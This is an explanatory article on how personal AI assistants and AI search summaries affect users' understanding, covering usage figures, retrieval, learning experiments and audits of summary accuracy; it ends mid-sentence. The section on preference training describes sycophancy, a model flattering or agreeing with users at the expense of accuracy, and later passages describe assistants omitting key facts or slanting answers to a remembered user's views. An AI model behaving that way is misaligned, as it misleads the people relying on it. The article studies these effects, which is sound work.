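# Personal AI assistants and their effects on users' understanding: help, dependence, distortion and commercial incentives

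## What does a personal AI assistant do with information?

A personal AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system that answers questions, summarises material and carries out tasks for one user, often with a memory of past conversations. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A related product is the AI summary, a short text in which a model condenses one or more sources. Google now shows these summaries above its ordinary search results. People ask these systems many of the questions they used to ask a search engine or someone who knew the subject, so what they come to believe depends partly on how the system found its material and what it did with it.

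Earlier assistants, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, used narrow AI for limited jobs such as turning text into speech and working out which command a user had in mind. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at Google, date the first advanced assistants to the second half of 2023, when companies began to build assistants on large general-purpose models. They define an advanced assistant as one that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, who directs it in ordinary language. They expected such systems to become tutors and counsellors, and they warned of "heightened dependence on technology". These were predictions, since few people had yet used such an assistant for long.

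### How many people use them, and for what

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users by November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google's parent company announced in October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). AI Mode, a conversational form of Google Search, had over a billion by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had the largest audience, with more than 2.5 billion people a month in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. The companies supply all these numbers, and one person may appear in several of them.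 AI Overviews also appear without users asking for them, so their figure reflects how many people see them more than how many choose to use them.

Nearly half of the messages people send ChatGPT ask for knowledge or advice. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from usage statistics OpenAI released in October that practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health questions, made up 28.1% of messages in September 2026, and writing made up 21.4%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that people use about one message in five to look things up.

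OpenAI also sorts messages by intent. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) counts a message as "asking" when the user wants information or clarification, and as "doing" when the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. Asking is the largest category outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and only 32.2% of messages concern work. So for now, much consumer use looks more like consulting an adviser than like the delegated action central to Gabriel and colleagues' definition.

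These shares come from a language model that sorts a sample of a million messages a month, without any person reading them. The sample leaves out business accounts, users who keep their data out of training, and anyone with a declared age under 18. The age limit removes most schoolchildren, which matters for any question about learning. OpenAI's latest version of the series enlarged the monthly sample from 300,000 and restated earlier months, as Rijo explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026). Search Engine Journal reported that information seeking rose from 14% to 24% in the older series in the year to mid-2025. Because the series has since been revised, the present one-fifth is not evidence of a fall.

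OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT's search-like queries amount to about a fifth of Google's volume. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company counted every question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and that traffic data differ from that estimate. OpenAI has not explained how it compared its figures with Google's.

### How an assistant produces an answer

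A personal AI assistant is built around a language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The model stores what it learned in training across billions of numerical settings, rather than in entries it can look up, as in an encyclopedia. Its knowledge is also limited to what its training data cover.

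A model fresh from this training continues text. It does not yet reliably answer questions. Developers change that with further training, an important part of which is preference training: they adjust the model towards the responses that people, or a model of people's ratings, prefer. In a common version, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score *r* such that

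P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If response A leads by one point, raters would choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The score measures what raters liked, which for a medical question may differ from what was true, since raters often can't check. This gap is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In mathematics and programming, developers can train on answers that a computer marks right or wrong, but there is no such answer key for whether a particular person should take a particular drug.

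Retrieval makes up for the cut-off in the training data. When a question calls for recent or specialised material, the model writes one or more search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software copies passages from them into the model's context, which is the text it works from while writing an answer. Files the user uploads enter the context in much the same way. So does assistant memory, which is stored information about the user that the assistant brings into later conversations. For example, the software might add a note that the user has two children or prefers short replies.

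When the model starts to write, its context may hold the developer's standing instructions, some notes about the user, a dozen passages from the web and the conversation so far. The user sees a reply of a few paragraphs, perhaps with links.

### Five points at which the answer takes shape

A 61-year-old man might ask an assistant whether he should take a heart drug that his country's regulator approved last month. The model's training data predate the approval, so the answer depends heavily on what the assistant retrieves.

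The sources an assistant finds depend on the queries the model writes. A search for a drug's benefits will tend to bring up the manufacturer's announcement and the news stories that repeat it, while a search for the trial report or the regulator's assessment brings up drier but more useful documents. The user may never learn what the assistant's queries were. Search engine rankings aren't neutral either, but someone using a search engine writes the query, can see who published each result, and can try other words if the list looks thin.

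Suppose the search returns twenty pages and the assistant uses four. With a list of all twenty, the reader could choose which to read, going straight to the regulator and skipping the clinic that sells the drug. The links under the assistant's answer identify only the four pages it used, so the reader can't tell from them what the other sixteen were.

Omissions by the assistant are even harder to notice. Perhaps the trial excluded people with kidney disease, and this man has kidney disease. A summary can leave this out and still be accurate in every sentence, so checking each one against its link would reveal no error. The exclusion is in the trial report, but many readers who opened the report would stop at the abstract.

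Wording can sway a reader even when the facts are complete. If 2 in 100 people on a placebo have a heart attack over three years, compared with 1 in 100 on a drug, it is accurate to say either that the drug "halves the risk" or that it "prevents one heart attack for every hundred people treated", but the first sounds far more impressive. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) argues that a model's framing can shape which considerations a person treats as decisive, even when that person feels the conclusion is entirely their own. A reader who opens several search results sees how different authors word the matter, and any disagreement between them is a clue that it is unsettled. An assistant's answer shows that disagreement only if the model includes it.

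Finally, the assistant may adapt the answer to this user. If it remembers his kidney disease, it can raise the exclusion that a general article would make hard to find, which is a real advantage over any list of links. But it might also put the side effects first and the benefit last because it remembers his complaints about drug companies. Search engines also tailor their rankings, by location for instance, but the pages they link to usually read the same for everyone. Two people who asked an assistant the same question could get different accounts and have no reason to suspect it.

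Comparing the assistant with an ideal reader of search results would be unfair, because many people click on the first link or on none, and a trial report is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. The difference between search and an assistant is also less clear now that Google puts a summary above its list of links. Still, a list leaves readers to select and weigh the sources themselves, and they know they have to do this, even if they do it badly.

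### Reliance, dependence and distortion

Handing over that work is cognitive offloading, the use of an external tool for mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Guingrich and colleagues give the example of saving passwords on a computer. They add that habitually using a tool may weaken the underlying ability until the person cannot do the task without it.

Guingrich and colleagues study a narrower case, "belief offloading", which has three conditions. A person adopts a belief because of how the AI system framed, combined or recommended it, then reasons from the belief or acts on it, and continues to be guided by it afterwards. The man with the heart drug would meet all three if he took it because of the assistant's framing and was still recommending it to friends a year later. They argue that this differs from ordinary testimony because the system generates a synthesis, whereas a human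 witness passes on a belief they already hold. The contrast seems overdrawn, since a pharmacist also assembles advice from several sources. The paper is conceptual, and it defines the idea precisely enough to test but does not measure how often such offloading happens.

Four further terms separate things that discussions of assistants often run together.

- **Reliance** is accepting an assistant's answer or judgement instead of forming one's own. It can be perfectly sensible, as when the man lets the assistant explain a term in the drug's leaflet.
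- **Overreliance** is accepting the answer when it is wrong, or when the user had good reason to decide alone. The second half of the definition covers questions such as whether a small gain in life expectancy is worth daily nausea, where the man's own priorities should settle the matter.
- **Dependence** is lasting reliance that leaves a person less able, or less willing, to manage without the assistant.
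- **Distortion** is a change in a user's beliefs, caused by the assistant, that makes them less accurate or less well supported.

Dependence and distortion can occur separately. For example, a woman who takes nine medicines might ask an assistant about every change to them for two years and get correct answers. She understands her treatment well, but she no longer reads the leaflets and would not know how to manage if the service closed. Her neighbour, who consults an assistant about twice a year and can read a leaflet himself, might get a summary that omits a warning about alcohol and go on believing that he can safely drink wine with the drug. More accurate answers would protect him but would not reduce her dependence.

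### What an experiment can show

Testing the model is not enough to find out how common either condition is. Gabriel and colleagues complained in 2024 of an "evaluation gap" in which researchers mostly tested models in isolation and so missed what happens when people use them.

Usage logs cover real behaviour on a huge scale, but they don't measure what people understand. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. The logs would show the same rise whether users had found the assistant a good teacher or had lost the habit of working things out. It is also easy to draw the wrong conclusions about causes from logs. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on ordinary search results less often when an AI summary appeared,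 but, as EconoTimes points out, the study did not establish that the summaries were responsible. Google may show summaries more often for simple questions, which need no click anyway.

Surveys are a weak way to measure whether an assistant helped people understand something, because someone with a false belief about a drug will report understanding it. Comparing users with non-users does not solve this. If people who ask assistants about medicines scored lower on a test of medical knowledge, the assistants might have misinformed them, or people who already knew less might have been more likely to ask.

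In a randomised experiment, researchers might randomly assign half of a thousand people to an assistant and the other half to a list of search results, give everyone the same question about a drug, and test them all afterwards. Because the assignment is random, the two groups will be alike on average in prior knowledge, education, health and other traits that nobody thought to measure. The difference between their average scores then estimates the effect of the assistant, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce. The same method can isolate one of the five points of influence. For example, researchers could give everyone the same answer but include the sentence about kidney disease for only half of them.

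The design of a test determines what its result means. Researchers need a question with a known answer to detect distortion. To detect dependence, they have to take the assistant away and see how people manage, preferably after months of use, but a laboratory session lasts about an hour. The result also applies to the model participants used, which may be out of date by the time the study appears. The comparison group matters too, because an assistant that does better than no help at all may still teach people less than a regulator's leaflet.

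## Do people understand more when an assistant explains?

A pupil who does her algebra homework with an assistant will probably hand in better homework, but she may not be able to explain the method once she has closed the laptop, or solve a similar problem by herself in an exam next month. Researchers have measured all three, often under the single name "learning outcomes", and have got different results.

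Performance with the assistant is the quality of someone's work while they have its help. Understanding just afterwards is how well they can answer questions about the material right after the explanation. Ability without the assistant is how well they do new tasks alone. This is ideally tested after days or weeks, though most experiments wait only a few minutes.

Assistants readily improve people's performance while they are using them. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomised study in which people with an assistant got higher marks for assignments in game theory and Python programming, regardless of what they already knew. Even those who mostly copied its answers generally outscored people who worked alone, so the marks partly reflected the assistant's work. ChatGPT also improved essays in an experiment with 117 participants,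 one of several that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews, but the researchers found no difference in how much the writers had learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere.

### Making a difficult text easier

A large experiment suggests that AI can usefully rewrite texts in plainer words, a narrower task than explaining a subject. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) tested 4,563 adults on 31 short texts from six subject areas. The researchers, who all work at Google, used a Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and instructed it to simplify each text while losing as little content as possible. They refined these instructions over 824 rounds, using other Gemini models to score trial rewrites for readability and for facts lost, added or distorted.

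Each participant read texts from one subject area in which they had no educational background. Some saw the originals, some the simplified versions and some both. After each text, they answered two five-option multiple-choice questions. The researchers had written the questions without seeing the simplified versions, so readers would have lost marks if a simplified version left out a necessary fact.

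Readers of the original texts answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2%. The difference is 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.3. The improvement was largest for biomedical research articles, at 14.6 points. It was 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law.

An average gain of 3.9 points is one extra correct answer in about every 26 questions. Guessing hides a little of the benefit. If someone who doesn't know an answer picks one of the five options at random, then the share of questions they really know is

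k = (c − 0.2) / 0.8,

where c is the share they get right. That share rises from about 30% to about 35%. So the typical reader of a simplified text still failed to grasp roughly two-thirds of what the questions asked about. The biomedical gain is of a different order. One more correct answer in seven could make a real difference to someone reading about a relative's diagnosis.

Participants who had to answer without looking back at the text scored up to 9 points lower, but simplification still raised their scores by about 4 points, so it did more than make facts easier to locate. Readers of the simplified texts also felt more confident, even in biology and in literature and philosophy, which were not listed among the areas where accuracy improved.

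A newer model might well do better than Gemini 1.5 Flash. But an everyday AI summary leaves out much more than these rewrites did, and may contain errors that no second model has checked for.

### Learning by chat or by search

Simplification rewords material for readers, while a chatbot also finds it for them. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun predicted that users would therefore gain shallower knowledge, even from the same facts, because they would no longer discover the sources and piece them together themselves. In the journal PNAS Nexus, they reported seven experiments with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

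*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, read up on the subject with either ChatGPT or Google search, and then wrote the friend some advice. In the second, 1,979 people received identical findings, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overviews for advice on a healthier life.

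People who read model summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. The advice they wrote was shorter, and their texts were more alike. Another 1,501 people, who did not know how the writers had done their research, rated the advice based on model summaries as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

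The experiment with identical findings is especially informative because it rules out the possibility that ChatGPT supplied worse facts. However, these measures capture knowledge only indirectly. Participants rated their own learning, and they may have written short advice because they knew little or because they didn't want to write more, since their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice.

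Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and two colleagues looked for the same effect in *Search or Chat?* (2026) and did not find it. They randomly gave 194 people either a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to research one of four debated claims, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against the claim before and after their research. Chatbot users averaged 2.77 new arguments and search users 2.58. The reasoning behind participants' own opinions, scored from 0 to 4, averaged 2.82 for chatbot users and 2.85 for search users. Neither difference was statistically significant.

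This does not show that the two tools are equally good. The researchers planned for 202 participants, enough to detect a moderate effect, and their standard errors are consistent with chatbot users finding anywhere from about 0.4 fewer arguments to about 0.8 more. They also chose familiar debates, where most people already know the main arguments and any tool has little to add. By contrast, planting a vegetable garden is new to many people and requires practical knowledge, which advice may reveal better than a list of arguments.

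Time spent may best explain why the results differ. Melumad and Yun's participants spent less time on summaries than on search, while Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's spent more time with the chatbot, an average of 479 seconds against 329. If shallow learning comes from doing less work, as Melumad and Yun believe, it should disappear when people work just as long. This explanation is a guess, though, because nobody assigned the participants their working times.

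A smaller study had a similar result to Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 university students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. The students wrote richer and more precise requests to ChatGPT, but outside experts did not give broadly better grades to the essays they wrote after using it. Because the students could consult their notes while writing, the essays tested their ability to put material together more than their memory of it.

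### What people can do once the assistant is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on later ability, in which nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics. Some used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a tutoring version that gave hints drawn up with teachers and withheld the answer, and some used neither. While pupils had access, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%.

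Then the pupils sat an exam without AI. The paper's earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutoring version removed most of this loss, but its 127% improvement in practice brought no comparable improvement in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well.

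Adults with years of experience show a similar gap. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did their study at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious commercial reason to welcome the result. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several processes at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the full solution if they asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

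The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand, according to Anthropic's summary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average hand-coder did better than about 77% of those with the assistant. The gap was largest in debugging (finding and explaining mistakes in code). The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which could easily be chance. It did help people finish, since four hand-coders ran out of time on the second task and nobody with the assistant did.

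Both experiments leave open how long the loss lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports testing 55 students immediately and again two days later. Those who had worked without AI scored higher both times. After two days, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. The recall question was a little unfair to students who had not written the code themselves, although they had submitted it as their own.

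### Ten minutes of help with fractions

In October 2026, Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* reported that brief AI help could erode people's motivation. The article was based on *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant every fraction problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any of these, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

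| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without help: AI group | Correct without help: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the top row is partly an artefact of how participants were excluded, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, but weak participants with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had help, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. Over three problems, that is about one fewer correct answer for every six people.

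The difference in skipping, which is the evidence about motivation, was not statistically significant in that larger, better-controlled experiment. It was significant in the reading experiment, but there the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as skipped. So the evidence that people did worse alone is stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner.

Liu and colleagues asked participants in the fractions experiments not to use outside help on the final problems, but some may have done so anyway. When Shen and Tamkin ran pilot studies on an online platform, about a third of their no-AI group used AI, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. They then moved to another platform and recorded participants' screens. Secret use of AI in the fractions experiments could have hidden part of the effect or exaggerated it, depending on which group cheated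 more.

GPT-5 is no longer among the newest models, but a better one probably would not have changed these results. The assistant already had all the answers to the fraction problems, but the participants still lacked practice in solving them afterwards.

### The brain-activity study and its critics

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous study on this subject, but it may also be the least reliable. Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. Only 18 people took part in a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and those who had worked unaided used ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting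 from them. Some of this persisted when they later wrote alone.

Kosmyna and colleagues called the pattern "cognitive debt". The metaphor comes from "technical debt", a term the programmer Cunningham coined in 1992 for the trouble that follows shipping unfinished code (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026).

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praise the data but think the conclusions go too far. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on the brain recordings, and they do not make clear how consistently they corrected for running so many. At the usual threshold, that many tests would produce around 50 "significant" results even if there were no real effects.

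The brain measure is also easy to misread. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count does not mean little brain activity. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more such connections than the group without tools. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Even the quoting result fits the idea of cognitive debt poorly, because people who used a search engine had also handed over part of the work, yet could quote from their essays as well as those who used no tools.

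Only a modest finding about behaviour holds up, which is that people remember less of an essay when a machine wrote most of it. The programming students who could not recall their own code give this some support. Neither result is evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain or that its users think less well in general.

### Why a finished answer can cost learning

Psychologists had a likely explanation long before chatbots. Recalling something, which they call retrieval practice, strengthens the memory of it more than rereading does. Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow learning at first but improve memory later.

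One of Liu and colleagues' example problems was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Someone working alone has to remember that subtracting fractions requires a common denominator, turn 1/2 into 4/8, subtract to get 3/8, and then multiply to get 15/48, or 5/16. If they make a mistake, they are shown the correct solution and can see where they went wrong. Someone who types "answer?" receives 5/16 without recalling any of these steps, and makes no mistake to learn from. Shen and Tamkin likewise think the participants who coded by hand learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them, which would explain why the gap between groups was largest in debugging.

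However, effort does not always help people learn. Cognitive load theory distinguishes the effort of connecting and organising ideas, which builds knowledge, from effort that hinders learning. A patient learns little about her treatment by puzzling over "myocardial infarction", so an assistant can write "heart attack" and leave her free to think about the treatment. This would explain an apparent contradiction in the evidence, since Guidroz and colleagues removed the effort of decoding the text, while the plain chatbot in Turkey removed the effort of doing the mathematics.

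One small experiment suggests that handing over part of the thinking to AI can change what people learn as well as how much. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, Momeni and Hoeber (2026) had 36 people research an unfamiliar topic in two sessions a week apart. Half organised their findings with AI summaries, which they could correct and check, and the other half wrote their own notes. The summary users resumed work faster in the second session and covered more concepts in a final text. The note-takers made richer connections between concepts and felt more certain of what they knew. With 18 people in each group, this is weak evidence at most, but it fits the idea that writing notes forces people to work out how concepts relate.

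Liu and colleagues suggest another reason persistence may fall. If answers always arrive within seconds, ten minutes of unaided work may come to feel unreasonably long, which makes it more tempting to ask for help again. People who never struggle also don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments did not test either idea.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time studying the kinds of problem that AI can easily answer, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. A fifteen-minute experiment cannot detect this sort of lasting harm, but the researchers could not assign students to use ChatGPT, so other changes in those years may have played a part.

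### Does it matter if the tool is always there?

People constantly give up skills to tools and seldom miss them. Few people who own a calculator practise long division, and a driver whose phone gives directions may never learn the streets of a new city. If the assistant is always available, an experiment that takes it away without warning tests a situation that rarely occurs. On this view, the relevant comparison is between people with an assistant and people without one, and those with an assistant usually do better. They can also spend the time they save on things they care about more.

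Liu and colleagues reply that some skills are steps towards others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, however good the calculator. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it, because the participants were adults who had presumably already learned fractions. The argument is strongest for people who are still learning. Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical training, use the term "never-skilling" for failing to acquire an ability in the first place. Most of the experiments described here measure something closer to never-skilling than to the decay of an old skill.

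Shen and Tamkin raise a different objection, that people need skill to supervise the tool. Unlike a calculator, which almost never gets a sum wrong, an assistant that writes software sometimes makes mistakes. In their experiment, the programmers who had relied on one were worst at questions that involved spotting mistakes. Better models will make fewer errors, which will weaken this objection for routine work but not remove it where a rare error is serious and the person in charge is answerable for it.

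Even a perfectly accurate assistant needs someone to ask it the right question. Someone who has never read about a drug trial may not think to ask which patients a trial excluded.

Losing a skill seems harmless when its only use is to produce an answer that the tool reliably produces. The calculator is the standard example, but even there, according to *The calculator analogy*, the effect on pupils depended heavily on how teachers used it. The argument that the loss is harmless is much weaker for skills that people also use to learn other things or to judge the answers they get. Reading comprehension is such a skill, and the loss in Liu and colleagues' reading experiment was about twice as large, in standardised terms, as in their better-controlled fractions experiment.

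### When assistants have helped

In a randomised trial, students learned more when they had access to a general AI assistant. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students studied a topic with or without AI, then took a supervised test on which nobody was supposed to use it. A single study session raised scores by about one standard deviation for students without AI, and by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation more for those with access to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, which attributes the trial to Contractor and Reyes, gives the benefit as 0.27 standard deviations among 211 students. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile.

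A smaller gain remained a week later. The students with AI did not rate their knowledge any higher, so they seem to have learned without noticing. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because AI access made students more likely to break the rules on the first test. Excluding those who admitted doing so reduced the gain to 0.15.

How these students used the assistant may partly explain why they learned more while the pupils in Turkey learned less. Contractor and Reyes found the gains mainly among students who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split in recordings of their programmers. Twelve people who increasingly left the coding to the assistant, or had it fix their errors, averaged under 40% on the quiz. Another twelve, who asked for explanations, averaged 65% or more. Seven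 of these asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they finished faster than everyone except the people who delegated everything.

Liu and colleagues asked the participants in their second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, and the 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%. The control group solved 77%, so asking for hints was associated with no visible harm or benefit.

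This doesn't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking better questions, because people chose how to use these assistants, and those who ask for explanations may be keener or more able to begin with. The remaining 12% of Liu and colleagues' AI group said they had not used the assistant, and they solved 89% of the final problems. They did much better than the control group despite having almost the same experience, which suggests that people who ignore an assistant are different to start with. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, has the same limitation. Yao concludes that qualifying rounds for contests that ban AI let through people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it in place of practice, but the records cannot show that either habit made them better or worse programmers.

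Experiments that assign people to different versions of an assistant avoid this problem. The tutoring chatbot in Turkey is the clearest case, and it mainly prevented a loss. Other teaching systems have produced gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people practising mathematics. Those who could consult worked solutions by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Gains from solutions by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains with ChatGPT's. In this study, the program controlled when the help appeared and what it covered, and learners had problems to solve before and after.

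*AI Cosmos* (2026) compares a system built for teaching with a plain assistant. Learners who used the teaching system gained 0.56 standard deviations more, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 1.05. Its advantage over a model acting as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34, and could have been due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the model teach, and less from the rest of the software.

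Reviews that pool many trials tend to be favourable. *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But results can vary widely around such averages. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, twelve trials of personalised learning aids show an average gain in knowledge of 0.53 standard deviations, but a new trial's result would probably fall anywhere from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. An average may also combine marks for work done with AI and scores on tests taken without it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effect between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, which is a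 reason to doubt that more capable models will teach better by themselves.

How much the learner already knows probably matters too. Studies of teaching have found that support which helps beginners can be useless to people who know the subject, or even hold them back, as Momeni and Hoeber point out. In Google's experiment, simplification tended to help most on the questions that readers of the original text found hardest. The three largest gains in the share of correct answers, of 38, 28 and 28 percentage points, were all on questions about biomedical articles.

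## How accurate are AI summaries, and do readers notice errors?

Researchers tuned the simplified texts in Google's experiment to preserve the facts. The AI summaries that appear above search results, and the news summaries that assistants give, reach readers without that tuning. Several groups have measured how accurate these everyday summaries are, but they have counted quite different things as errors.

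### Kinds of error

In spring 2026, one of Google's AI Overviews wrongly said that the crewed Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The pages it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), who give the example in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, point out that someone who reads only the overview cannot detect such an error.

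Other claims are unsupported, meaning no cited source makes them. A parent asked Google whether she should call a doctor after her child bumped their head, and the overview told her to keep the child awake. None of the cited pages gave that instruction, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical AI Overviews. To discover this, she would have had to read every cited page, and Xu and colleagues found that a typical overview cites eight pages.

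An omission can be more serious than either. For *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) had two assistants summarise short animated videos in which a car hits a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit anyone, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026).

Overgeneralisation extends a finding beyond the people or conditions that researchers studied. Suppose a heart drug reduced heart attacks in a trial of people over 60 with healthy kidneys. A summary that reads "the drug prevents heart attacks" omits the participants' age and kidney health, and the fact that the result came from a trial.

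A summary misattributes a claim when it credits someone who did not make it. If it credits a regulator with a sentence from a manufacturer's press release, the sentence may still be true, but the reader will give it more weight than it deserves. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier audit of ChatGPT's search feature that found confident misattribution in most of the cases it tested.

### One claim in nine

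Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 Google searches using queries from Google's lists of trending searches, and 7,583 of them returned an AI Overview. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each overview into single factual claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
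|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it in less specific terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The last three rows total 11.0% before rounding, or about one claim in nine. The automated verdicts seem trustworthy, since human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked. However, the software that split up the overviews missed about a sixth of their facts, so nobody tested those. The method also cannot find omissions, because it examines only the claims in an overview.

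An unsupported claim may still be true. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but the tickets may well have been there. Overviews about the weather scored worst, largely because Google takes temperatures from a live feed. The forecasts on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers' software read them, often hours or days later. The software did not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

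A claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites that overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all links on the first page of results. The top three links, which people are most likely to read, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. Better sources alone would not solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found that source quality was largely unrelated to how faithfully the overviews reported the sources.

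For a reader, the more useful number is the chance that a whole summary contains at least one unsupported claim. If a summary makes six claims and each has a one-in-nine chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, that chance is

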